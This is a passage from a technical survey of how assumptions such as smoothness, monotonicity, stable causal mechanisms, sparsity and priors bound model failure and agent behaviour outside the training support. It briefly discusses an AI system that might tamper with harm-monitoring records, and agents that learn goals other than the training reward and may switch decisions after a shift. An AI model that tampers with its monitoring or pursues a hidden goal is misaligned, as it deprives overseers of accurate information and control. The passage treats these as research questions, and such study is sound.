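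Khan and colleagues tested the method in two semi-synthetic studies, which combine real data with simulated policies. The first used 1,299 yeast records in four classes, and each action was a guess at a record's class. The old policy never guessed a class to which a fitted model gave a probability below 5%, but the new policy sometimes did. With L = 1, the fitted function satisfied the assumption in 78.5% of samples of 1,000 records, 0.2% of samples of 2,000 and none of 3,000 or more. With L = 2, it did so in every sample of 4,000 but in only 10.6% of samples of 10,000, so a false assumption can go undetected in thousands of observations, even on the support. With L between 3 and 5, the intervals from samples of 10,000 contained the true value, to within 0.01, about 97% to 98% of the time. These assumptions are weak, since with L = 5 a change of 0.2 in one variable that runs from 0 to 1 allows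 any change in the average outcome.

The second study used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose featured articles at random. Khan and colleagues simulated a policy that showed only promising articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, then asked what the click rate would be if fewer users had this restriction. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits lacked the data needed to answer. With L = 1, the smoothness intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the no-assumption bounds. The fitted model alone overestimated the click rate. For larger values of L, the intervals consistently overlapped with the 95% confidence interval that Khan and colleagues calculated from the random display of articles.

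They advise against fixing L in advance. One can instead ask how large L could be before a decision changes. The earlier model fails on 1% of on-support inputs, and 4% of its inputs are off-support. Suppose every off-support input is 4 units from a point with a 2% failure rate.

| L | Upper limit on off-support failures | Upper limit overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6% | 1.20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 1.84% |
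| 0.10 | 42% | 2.64% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 4.96% |

A developer who can tolerate a 2% failure rate needs L, the most the failure rate can change per unit of distance, to be no more than 0.06. Two tested points 1 unit apart with failure rates of 1% and 9% would rule that out, because L would have to be at least 0.08. But tests can only give a lower limit on L, because the failure rate may change more sharply outside the training support than between any points tested.

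This is a concern at the edge of the support. Yang and colleagues note that Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can solve all the short examples of an arithmetic task yet fail sharply on longer ones. The choice of distance also matters. In a space with very many dimensions, most points are far apart, so the bounds become loose. Khan and colleagues also prove that, with d variables and n data points, the worst-case mean squared error of any estimate of the bound shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)). With eight variables, as in the yeast data, halving that error takes about 32 times as much data.

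Stronger smoothness assumptions allow much stronger conclusions. A holomorphic function equals a power series near every point, so its values in any small region determine it throughout a connected domain. For classes of such functions, *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives rates at which error outside the training support shrinks as the data grow, which depend on how regular the function is and on the support of the test distribution. No finite set of measurements can refute the bare assumption that the true function is holomorphic, because some polynomial passes through any finite set of points and every polynomial is holomorphic.

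### Smoothness of the model and of the world

A developer can check how smooth a model is without testing it on unfamiliar inputs. In a network made of linear layers and units that replace negative numbers with zero, each linear layer has a largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the product of these factors is an upper limit on L. This limit is often loose, but it holds for every input, including those outside the training support. If a classifier's score for an input is 3 points above its decision threshold and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, its answer cannot change within 6 units of that input.

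Checking that a model is smooth rules out erratic behaviour near a tested input, but bounding its failure rate also requires an assumption about the task. The failure rate p(x) depends on how the correct answer varies as well as on what the model does, and nobody can read the correct answer from the weights. For example, a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly smooth, but it fails wherever a different answer is correct.

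### Monotonicity

Assuming a direction of change is sometimes more credible than assuming a maximum rate. A function is monotone if p(x) ≤ p(x′) whenever x comes before x′ in some chosen order. Khan and colleagues give the example of a medical risk score, where a doctor may expect average outcomes to move in only one direction as the score rises.

Suppose a model's failure rate never falls as tasks get harder, an assumption called monotonicity. Suppose also that the model fails on 2% of the hardest tasks tested, and that the 4% of tasks outside the support are harder still. The model must then fail on at least 2% of the off-support tasks, which raises the lower limit on its overall failure rate from 0.96% to 1.04%. The upper limit stays at 4.96%. Monotonicity would lower it only if the off-support tasks were easier than some tested ones.

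Tests on the support can refute monotonicity by showing that the failure rate drops from one difficulty level to a higher one, but they cannot rule out a reversal beyond the support. Monotonicity can also be combined with smoothness, but then there is no simple closed-form solution.

### Stable mechanisms

Someone who knows how the data arise may know which parts of the process can change in deployment. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) turns such knowledge into bounds. It uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps determine the second. A variable's mechanism is the rule and random influences that produce its value. An extra node points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between a training domain and the deployment domain, and all other mechanisms must stay the same.

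A quantity, such as a classifier's error rate, is partially transportable if the training data and the diagram imply an upper limit on it. Formally, the limit q must satisfy

E[ψ] ≤ q for every set of causal models that fits the training data and the diagram

where E[ψ] is the average of the quantity in the deployment domain. The lowest such q is the classifier's worst-case risk there.

One example has ten binary causes and a binary label Y. The label records whether an odd number of the causes equal 1, except that random noise flips it 20% of the time. In the two training domains, another variable, W, almost always indicates whether the noise flipped the label, but in deployment it is no better than a coin toss. The last variable, Z, copies Y 90% of the time and W the other 10%. The mechanisms that generate the causes and W may change, but those that generate Y and Z stay fixed.

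| Classifier uses | Error in training domains | Error in deployment | Worst case under the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% and 4% | 49% | 100% |
| The causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% and 5% | 4% | 10% |

The last column follows from the mechanisms. W could come to give the wrong value for the noise every time, so a classifier that relies on it could always be wrong. The noise in Y affects 20% of cases whatever happens to Y's causes. Z can differ from Y only when it copies W, which happens 10% of the time. Choosing the classifier with the lowest training error would therefore give the worst guarantee. Relying only on the direct causes of Y would be safe, but relying on Z, an effect of Y, would give a better guarantee.

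In more complex cases, Jalaldoust and colleagues search for the worst case by computer. With discrete variables, they can replace all unobserved influences on a variable with a single index that selects which function determines its value. A binary variable with one binary cause needs only four functions (always 0, always 1, copy the cause, or reverse it). They then find the index probabilities that maximize the error while reproducing the training data. If two domains share a mechanism, its index must have the same probabilities in both. For larger problems, they use neural networks to represent the mechanisms.

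Data from several training domains can refute part of the diagram. If the diagram assumes that Z has a stable mechanism, but Z responds differently to the same values of Y and W in two training domains, that assumption is false. Even if Z responds the same way in every training domain, its mechanism may change in deployment.

### Worst-case risk in linear models

For linear models, one can write the worst case as a formula. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, assume that data in every environment come from

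X = A + η and Y = β*·X + ξ

X is a list of input variables, Y is the number to predict, and A is a shift that differs between environments. The true effects β* and the joint distribution of the noise terms η and ξ are the same everywhere. The noise terms may be correlated, for example because an unobserved variable affects both X and Y, so ordinary regression can give a misleading estimate of β*.

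Environments that shift X in different directions help to separate real effects from this correlation, but they identify β* only along the directions in which X shifted. Let βˢ be that identified part. The other part could be arbitrarily large, which would make the worst-case error infinite, so Kostin and colleagues assume that the length of β* is at most C. The unidentified part then has length at most C_ker = √(C² − ‖βˢ‖²). For a model with coefficients β, the worst-case robust risk is

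γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀβ‖)² + γ(βˢ − β)ᵀM(βˢ − β) + (the model's squared error without any shift)

In the first term, γ′ limits the squared size of shifts in new directions, and Rᵀβ is the part of the model that responds to them. The second term covers shifts in directions seen during training, where M describes the shifts and γ scales them.

Suppose C is 5 and βˢ has length 3, so the unidentified part has length at most 4. Deployment brings a shift of size 1 in one new direction, where the true effect could be anything from −4 to 4. A model that has a coefficient of 0 in this direction adds at most 4² = 16 to its squared error. A model with a coefficient of 1 there could add (4 + 1)² = 25, if the true effect is −4.

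The best model does not use new directions at all if the shifts in them are large enough. For small shifts, the best model uses some of the information in those directions, because the correlations seen in training still help to predict Y.

The ranking of methods changes when deployment brings shifts in new directions. Anchor regression protects against stronger versions of the shifts seen in training, and it is the best choice when deployment brings only such shifts. Ordinary least squares regression lacks this protection. But neither method removes coefficients in directions that never shifted, since they improve predictions on the training data. When X shifts in those directions, the worst-case error of both methods grows in proportion to γ′, and faster than necessary. If all the shifts are in new directions, anchor regression loses its advantage.

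Kostin and colleagues found a similar pattern in gene-expression data from single cells. Each of 28 problems was to predict the activity of one gene from that of three others. They trained models on ordinary cells and on cells in which researchers had disabled one of the three predictor genes. When the test cells had the same gene disabled, anchor regression and a related method did best. When some of the test cells had a different predictor gene disabled, both did worse than ordinary regression. The model that minimised the worst-case risk did better than either, and its lead grew with the share of such cells. These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee the method's performance, because gene activity need not follow the linear equations.

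The data refute a chosen C if βˢ is longer than C, and clear curvature in the training data would refute the linear model. But the data put no upper limit on the true effect in any direction in which no training environment shifted X.

### Simple rules

Another approach is to assume that the true rule is simple. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel is always red. The training data fit a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the wrong answer when it is yellow, though nobody expects a real classifier to behave this way.

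Aaronson and colleagues exclude such rules by assuming sparsity, which means that the true rule depends on at most k of the n input features and the learner considers only rules that do the same. The features that the true rule and the learned rule use, taken together, must also have the same joint distribution in training and deployment. All other features may change in any way. With high probability, every sparse rule that fits the training data then has error at most ε in deployment, given a number of examples that grows roughly as

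(D + k log n)/ε

where D measures how flexible the rules are once the k features have been chosen. Looking for the relevant features among a million candidates instead of a thousand only doubles the k log n term.

In the colour-and-shape case, allowing only one feature excludes AND and OR but leaves the colour rule and the shape rule. If the designer wanted the colour rule and the model learned the shape rule, both features are relevant. Their joint distribution changes when mismatched objects appear, so the theorem does not apply and accuracy may still be as low as 80%.

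Sparsity also depends on the choice of features. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. The evidence that emeralds are green fits "emeralds are grue" equally well. The second rule looks more complicated because it depends on time, but Goodman argued that people who had grown up with "grue" as a basic concept would find "green" the complicated one. Aaronson and colleagues partly answer this by extending their theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features, so rotating the coordinates no longer matters. If no rule that uses at most k features fits the data, then the assumed limit of k is wrong, but the data cannot show that a feature that never varied in training is irrelevant.

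Even with a short list of candidate rules, a link between training and deployment is still needed. Yang and colleagues prove that learning can fail off-support with only three candidates. With two possible answers, at least two of any three rules must agree on each input, so over infinitely many inputs some pair agrees infinitely often. If training covers only inputs on which that pair agrees, both rules produce the same labelled examples, and the learner must return the same function whichever rule is true. That function contradicts one of the two rules on every input where they disagree, so for at least one of the rules it is wrong on at least half of those inputs, weighted by how often they occur in deployment. When training does cover every input, enough examples will reveal every disagreement between a finite number of rules.

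Stronger results are possible if training covers the inputs in a fixed order, such as from shorter strings to longer ones. Yang and colleagues report two results that Chen, Ma and Li proved in 2025. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. If the true rule is an automaton with at most q states, the correct answers for all strings up to length 2q − 2 determine it (18 symbols for ten states). A learner that considers only such automata will then be right on strings of any length, but the result does not cover a neural network that has fitted the same data with some other kind of function. For some richer classes of rules, such as those defined by linear context-free grammars, no program can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the grammar.

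These results also depend on the order. Yang and colleagues show that for any three or more rules and any number M, there are M training inputs that leave at least two of the rules indistinguishable. A result about length therefore need not hold for other changes, such as a change in the number of reasoning steps.

A learner can be right even when the data haven't ruled out the alternatives. Suppose the true answer is always 0, and each rival rule gives 1 on exactly one input. Any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many of these rivals, so a learner that tries "always 0" first is right from the start only because of the order in which it tries the rules.

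### A prior over functions

Bayesian analysis replaces a strict order of preference with probabilities. A prior gives each candidate function a probability before the data arrive, and the posterior gives the updated probabilities afterwards. For two functions f and g, Bayes's rule implies

P(f | data) / P(g | data) = [P(f) / P(g)] × [P(data | f) / P(data | g)]

If f and g are indistinguishable, they make the training data equally probable, so the last ratio is 1. The ratio of their posterior probabilities therefore equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, however much data arrives.

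Suppose an analyst assigns prior probabilities to the four colour-and-shape rules a model may have learned: 50% to colour, 30% to shape and 10% each to AND and OR. After a million matched objects, these probabilities are unchanged, and the expected accuracy in deployment is 92%. Another analyst, who gives 10% to colour and 70% to shape, expects 84%. Both priors fit the data equally well, so the analysts cannot use the data to settle their disagreement. Experiments that measure inductive bias can make one prior more credible than another, but they provide evidence about the training procedure rather than about the labels.

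*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses priors to bound the probability that an action will cause harm. The system keeps a list of theories about the world, and each theory predicts what the system will observe and how likely an action is to be harmful. A guardrail blocks an action if the upper bound on its probability of harm is too high.

Their first bound looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, by choosing the one with the highest value of

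(posterior probability of the theory) × (probability of harm according to the theory)

After enough data, the chosen theory predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. This requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero, and the observations to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. It also requires that no two theories predict the same distribution of observations, which excludes exactly the cases where training data leave the answer open. Suppose two indistinguishable theories have posteriors of 90% and 10%, and predict harm with probabilities of 10% and 50%. Multiplying each posterior by its harm probability gives 0.09 and 0.05, so the method chooses the first theory and sets the upper limit at 10%. If the second theory is true, the real risk is 50%, and more data of the same kind will never correct the mistake.

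The stronger of their other bounds doesn't require observations to be independent or theories to differ. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. The upper limit is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. In the last example, the second theory has 10% of the total, so it remains if α is at most 0.1, and the limit is then 50%.

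Bengio and colleagues prove that this limit holds at every point in time, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

In the proof, the expected value of 1 divided by the true theory's posterior never rises as data arrive, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. Nobody can obtain that prior from the data, and if the developer sets it too high, the method may discard the true theory.

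The same paper describes a case that no amount of ordinary data can resolve. In one theory, "harm" is what actually happens to people, and in another it is whatever the monitoring system records as harm. As long as the monitoring works, the two theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. If the monitoring fails, the data will favour the second theory, although the first describes what people care about. With a small enough α, the system will probably keep both theories until the first failure. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block tampering before it ever happens.

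Such caution can reduce the agent's reward, as Bengio and colleagues found in a simulated game. On each turn an agent chose one of ten options with unknown average rewards, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were common. The uniform prior covered 1,024 possible reward patterns, so a guarantee with δ = 5% would need α below about 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of computing posteriors over realistic theories.

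A later argument uses a prior over the models that training might produce. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider a system that only estimates probabilities and whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. With a guardrail in place, the system could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few of the predictors training could start from do this, and that nothing in training favors those that do. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

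The proof measures danger by the ideal posterior that the system is trained to learn, not by the world. The question of how the system handles unfamiliar inputs then becomes how closely training approaches that posterior. The argument does not cover mistakes caused by too little data. If the data do not distinguish a safe action from a harmful one, even a perfect copy of the posterior will keep the prior's odds between them.

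The table uses the examples in this section.

| Assumption | Effect on the range | Training data refute it if... | What they cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate changes by at most L per unit of distance | Upper limit falls from 4.96% to 1.84% (L = 0.05, distance 4) | Two tested points differ by more than L allows | Sharper changes off-support |
| The failure rate never falls as tasks get harder | Lower limit rises from 0.96% to 1.04% | It falls between two tested levels | A reversal on harder tasks |
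| Certain mechanisms are stable | Worst-case error is 10% for the classifier that uses Z | A "stable" mechanism differs between training domains | A change in deployment |
| Effects are linear and β* has length at most C | Worst-case error becomes finite | The data show curvature, or βˢ is longer than C | Large effects within C in directions that never shifted |
| The rule uses at most k features | One-feature rules exclude AND and OR, but accuracy may still be 80% | No rule with k features fits | A role for features that never varied |
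| The rule is an automaton with at most q states | Strings up to length 2q − 2 determine the rule | No automaton with q states fits | A rule that needs more states for longer strings |
| Indistinguishable functions have known prior probabilities | A single forecast, such as 92% | Never, as far as their proportions are concerned | Any other proportions |

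## What an agent's past choices imply about new situations

The assumptions in the last section also apply to models without aims. If a model is an agent that picks whatever it expects to work best, an observer can infer more about what it will do, because its expectations in a new situation must fit what it learned in training. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how well an observer could predict such an agent from records of its decisions and their results. The records sometimes rule out a decision, but only if the training situations were close to the new one.

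### Beliefs as a causal model

A structural causal model specifies the mechanism of every variable, and so implies how often each combination of values occurs. An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. Setting a value this way is different from observing it. For example, seeing smoke makes a fire more likely, but making smoke with a smoke machine need not (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

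Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it calculated the expected utility of each decision in some structural causal model and chose the best one. They call the model's probabilities the agent's beliefs, without claiming that the agent contains anything like the model. Utility is an observable number Y between 0 and 1, such as the training reward.

An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probability for every combination of observed values after every decision it could take there. This is a strong assumption about the agent's competence. Anyone with enough records can predict what a grounded agent will do in its training environment by calculating which decision has the highest average utility. But after an intervention, the agent's choice may depend on parts of its model that were never tested in training.

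The preference gap between decisions a and b is the expected utility of a minus that of b in the new situation, under the agent's model. The observer doesn't know that model, but can look for the smallest gap across all models that fit the records. If the smallest gap is above zero, the agent will not choose b. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. When there are only two options, the two are equivalent.

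### Two world models that fit the same records

Bellot and colleagues use a running example in which an agent chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1 and may affect the outcome. Doctors want to use the agent for patients who take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1.

There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer cannot tell apart. The last two columns give the outcomes that two possible world models predict for treatments 0 and 1, in that order, once the drug has fixed Z.

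| Patient type | Z in training | Y with treatment 0 | Y with treatment 1 | Model A, Z fixed at 1 | Model B, Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Both models match every training record. They differ only for patients of types 2, 3 and 5 at a blood pressure those patients never had in training. An agent with model A will prefer treatment 1 for patients on the drug, and an agent with model B will prefer treatment 0.

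Treatment 1 worked for every training patient whose blood pressure was at level 1 (Z = 1), but those patients had that blood pressure without the drug and may differ from the rest in other ways. The treatment may therefore not work for a patient whose blood pressure is at level 1 because of the drug. Both levels of Z appeared in training, but no type 2 patient had Z = 1, so that combination is off-support.

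The range of possible preferences follows from the no-assumption bound for missing outcomes. With treatment 1, 40% of all patients had Z = 1 and did well. Nobody knows how the 60% with Z = 0 would do on treatment 1, so the agent may expect it to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients. With treatment 0, 20% had Z = 1 and did well, so the range is 20% to 80%. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is its value in model B, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both limits would be −1 without any records, so the records narrow the range, but the agent could still prefer either treatment.

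### When the records rule out a decision

Theorem 1 extends this calculation to agents that see some information c, called the context, before they decide. Suppose an intervention fixes Z at the value z. The observer can rule out decision b if and only if some other decision a satisfies

(lowest expected utility of a) − (highest expected utility of b) > 0

where

lowest for a = Eₐ[Y | c, z]·Pₐ(c, z) / (Pₐ(c, z) + 1 − Pₐ(z))

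highest for b = (E_b[Y | c, z]·P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)) / (P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z))

Pₐ(z) is the probability that Z took the value z in training when the agent chose a, and Pₐ(c, z) is the probability that the context was also c. Eₐ[Y | c, z] is the average utility in those cases. 1 − Pₐ(z) is the probability that Z took another value. The outcomes of these other cases under the intervention are unknown, so the observer assumes the worst about them for a and the best for b.

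"If and only if" means the bound is sharp. Whenever the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two world models that both fit the records, one where the agent prefers b and one where it prefers something else.

If there is no context and Y is 0 or 1, the left side of the condition simplifies to

Pₐ(z, Y = 1) + P_b(z, Y = 0) − 1

In the medical example, the smallest gap is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Suppose instead that 95% of training patients had Z = 1. With treatment 1, 90% of all patients had Z = 1 and did well, and with treatment 0, 50% had Z = 1 and did badly. The smallest gap is then 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = +0.4, so every grounded agent will prefer treatment 1 for patients on the drug, whatever it believes about the 5% whose blood pressure the drug would change.

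When the decision affects neither Z nor the context, the condition for ruling out b becomes

P(c, z) × (average utility of a − average utility of b, given c and z) > 1 − P(z)

The advantage of a in familiar cases must exceed the share of cases that are unfamiliar, 1 − P(z). That advantage contributes at most P(z), so P(z) must be above one half. If z never occurred in training, the smallest possible gap is −1 and the agent's past choices are no help.

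Rare contexts make the condition harder to meet. Suppose the agent also sees whether the patient has a headache. Of the patients with Z = 1, 10% have one, and their success rates are the same as the others'. The left side of the condition is then about 0.045, below 0.05, so the observer can no longer rule out treatment 0 for patients with headaches. The drug might change who gets headaches, so the new patients with headaches may be quite different from the old ones.

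The theorem also assumes that the agent knows about the intervention. In the medical example, an agent that saw Z = 1 but didn't know about the drug would treat the patient like any training patient with that blood pressure, so it would choose treatment 1.

The theorem has a more serious limitation for safety. The real environment is itself one of the models that fit a grounded agent's records, so the observer can never rule out a dangerous decision that really would produce the most utility after the intervention.

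### Training in several environments

Theorem 2 covers agents that are grounded in several environments, in each of which someone has already fixed some of the variables that the new intervention will fix. The observer calculates the lowest utility of a and the highest utility of b from each environment, then keeps the best limit for each. Bellot and colleagues prove that the result is never looser than the bound from the original environment alone. (Their proof that it is sharp covers two environments.)

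For example, suppose the new intervention will fix both blood pressure and weight. In ordinary training, 40% of patients already had the required values of both, so the outcomes of the other 60% under the intervention are unknown. With treatment 1, 30% of all patients had both values and did well, compared with 10% with treatment 0. The smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore 0.3 − (0.1 + 0.6) = −0.4. The agent also trained in a trial where doctors fixed everyone's blood pressure. In that trial, 90% of patients had the required weight, so only 10% of outcomes are unknown. The corresponding shares were 75% and 25%, which makes the smallest possible gap 0.75 − (0.25 + 0.1) = +0.4.

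More varied training does not necessarily have this effect. Under this theorem, a trial that fixed patients' diets would not help, because the new intervention does not change diet.

### Changes that nobody has specified

A developer often knows that something will be different in deployment but not exactly how. For example, patients' blood pressure may have different causes at a hospital in another region. Theorem 3 covers an agent that knows only which variables' mechanisms will change. In that case, no amount of training data rules out any decision, and the smallest preference gap is −1 for every pair of decisions.

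Suppose the new mechanism gives every patient the opposite blood pressure from before. Nobody has observed any of these patients at their new level. The agent may believe that treatment 0 works for all of them and treatment 1 for none, or it may believe the reverse. Both beliefs are consistent with every training record.

Data about the new patients help, even without any treatment results. In Theorem 4 the agent and the observer both know how common each context is in the new environment, and the shifted variables are part of the context. If blood pressure is the whole context, the smallest gap for patients with Z = z is at least

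1 − [2 − Pₐ(z, Y = 1) − P_b(z, Y = 0)] / P_new(z)

where P_new(z) is the share of new patients with that blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues consider an older population in which 90% have Z = 1, compared with 40% in training. The limit is about −0.56 in favour of treatment 1 and −1 in favour of treatment 0. If P_new(z) is 100%, the limits are −0.4 and −0.8 as before. If it is 70% or less, the formula gives −1 or lower for both treatments and adds nothing.

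The −0.56 follows from counting patients. In training, 20% of patients had Z = 1 and did better with treatment 1, 20% had Z = 1 and did well with either, and 60% had Z = 0. In the worst case for treatment 1, the 10% of the new population without Z = 1 all come from the group that did better with it. That leaves 10% who do better with treatment 1 and 60% who may do better with treatment 0, so the gap is (0.1 − 0.6)/0.9 ≈ −0.56.

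The bound in Theorem 4 is not always sharp. The same kind of count for treatment 0 gives (−0.2 − 0.6)/0.9 ≈ −0.89, but the formula gives −1. An observer who uses the formula may therefore fail to rule out a decision that the data exclude.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Real agents don't learn their training environment perfectly. Bellot and colleagues call an agent approximately grounded if its probabilities are within a fixed total variation distance of the true ones, which they set at 0.1. In the medical example, the smallest gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They found the lower values by sampling nearby distributions, which can miss the worst case. Moving the full 0.1 of probability in the least favourable direction for each treatment gives −0.6 and −0.9.

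The agent may also choose the worse of two options when they are close in value. If it reliably rejects b only when a is better by more than λ, the observer must replace the zero in Theorem 1 with λ. In the constructed case, where the smallest gap is +0.4, the observer could still rule out treatment 0 for any λ below 0.4.

An agent may also have learned to pursue something other than the utility in the records. Suppose Y is a biomarker, and the agent is really maximising its own measure of health, Y\*. Bellot and colleagues assume that whenever Y is 1 in training, Y\* is also 1 with probability at least α. The smallest gap in favour of a is then at least

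α·Pₐ(z, Y = 1) − 1

With α = 0.9, this is −0.64 for treatment 1 and −0.82 for treatment 0. With α = 0, it is −1 for both.

This bound can never be positive, because neither α nor the probability can exceed 1. It narrows the range of possible preferences but never rules out a decision. The assumption limits how often Y\* is 0 when Y is 1, but the agent may still count every bad outcome as a good one. Ruling out a decision also requires a limit on how often Y\* is 1 when Y is 0. Suppose this happens at most 10% of the time. In the constructed case, the agent then expects at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from treatment 1 and at most 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.55 from treatment 0. The three terms in the second sum come from patients who had Z = 1 and did well, those who had Z = 1 and did badly but whom the agent may count as successes, and those whose blood pressure the drug would change. The agent therefore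 expects at least 0.26 more from treatment 1 than from treatment 0.

The table shows how these changes affect the smallest gap in favour of treatment 1.

| Assumptions | Medical example | Constructed case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, observed utility | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| Grounding to within 0.1 | −0.60 | +0.20 |
| Unspecified shift, but 90% of new patients have Z = 1 | −0.56 | +0.33 |
| Hidden utility, one-way limit with α = 0.9 | −0.64 | −0.19 |
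| Unspecified shift and no other data | −1 | −1 |

Knowledge of causes can narrow the range instead, as it does in partial transportability. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and the outcome, patients who already had Z = 1 would be representative of everyone on the drug. The gap in the medical example would then be exactly 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also tighten under the weaker assumption that this holds among patients who share the value of some other observed variable.

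They also consider what an observer can infer about an agent's beliefs on fairness and harm. A decision is counterfactually fair to someone if the agent expects the same utility as it would if that person had belonged to another group. Nobody observes the same person in both groups, so the possible values for the difference in expected utility always span a range of width 1 that includes zero. Behaviour therefore can't show that an agent "intends" to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

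Behaviour does limit beliefs about harm, which here means the chance that a patient does badly but would have done well with the default treatment. If a grounded agent's treatment works for 90% of patients, the agent must believe that it harms at most 10%. (The formula for harm in Theorem 6 is mistaken. If both treatments always worked, it would put the chance of harm at 100%. The correct upper limit is the smaller of the default's success rate and the chosen treatment's failure rate.)

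### Whether real agents meet the premises

Some theory supports describing capable agents with a world model. Levine explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that perform nearly optimally under every intervention in a large family. An observer who knows such an agent's utility can infer an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices. The observer varies an intervention gradually, notes where the agent switches decisions, and solves for the beliefs that would make it indifferent at that point. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves a related result for agents that can achieve many multi-step goals. But to use either theorem outside the training support, the observer would already have to know that the agent performs well there.

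The premise that agents choose the best option given their own beliefs and values is easier to test. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight language model, in a small grid maze where it had to collect a key, pass through a door and reach a goal. They decoded its apparent beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each state. They then calculated how much value it lost by not making the best move under those beliefs, with 0 meaning that it always made the best move. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.467 when they made the model move before reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved towards the wall anyway.

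Measurement error may account for part of this loss. After reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of held-out moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The decoder identified the exact position in 13.1% of held-out cases. The loss is also on a different scale from λ, so 0.268 can't be used directly in the corrected version of Theorem 1. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a language model reliably acts on what it knows. A limit λ measured in training might also be too small in a new situation.

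Bellot and colleagues also assume that every combination of observed values has a positive probability in the records, which lets the observer work out the results of every decision in every context. An observer who has only watched a finished agent prescribe treatment 1 has no results for treatment 0 and cannot calculate its highest utility from the agent's behaviour. In the colour-and-shape case, training never included a red square. For an intervention that makes a red object square, P(c, z) is zero and the smallest gap is −1, so the observer cannot use the records to rule out either label.

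The theorems also assume unlimited data and a system without feedback loops. They don't cover agents trained to follow fixed rules, such as never taking a certain kind of action, however useful it seems. Such an agent may be easier to predict than Theorem 1 implies, if the rule still holds in the new situation.

The agent's goal is the hardest premise to check. As Levine notes, many combinations of goal and world model fit the same behaviour, and agents trained on a reward often learn to pursue something else. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, object that a learned goal may be uncorrelated with the training goal after a shift, even if the two were correlated in training. They describe Bellot and colleagues' work as covering only goals that stay correlated with the training goal.

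That description is too narrow. The calculation with α requires a link between Y and Y\* only in training. The drug changes nothing for patients who already had Z = 1, so the link still applies to them, and the bound holds however the agent values the other patients' outcomes. If Y and Y\* agreed on every outcome in training, after both treatments, the gap of +0.4 in the constructed case would remain even if they always disagreed for patients whose blood pressure the drug changed.

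The objection is much stronger against the assumption that the goals agree so closely in training. Nobody can observe Y\*, so the records can't confirm any value of α. Two goals can also lead to the same choices while valuing the outcomes very differently. Suppose that in the constructed case, under the agent's own goal, treatment 1 has an average value of 0.51 and treatment 0 an average of 0.50 among patients with Z = 1, and treatment 1 is also slightly better for the others. The agent will choose treatment 1 throughout training, exactly as an agent that maximised Y would. But the smallest gap for patients on the drug is now 0.95 × 0.01 − 0.05 ≈ −0.04, so the agent may switch to treatment 0. Friedl and colleagues' theorem on ambiguous goals assumes only that two goals share the same best policies in training, which is a weaker condition than close agreement.

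## Goals that training cannot tell apart

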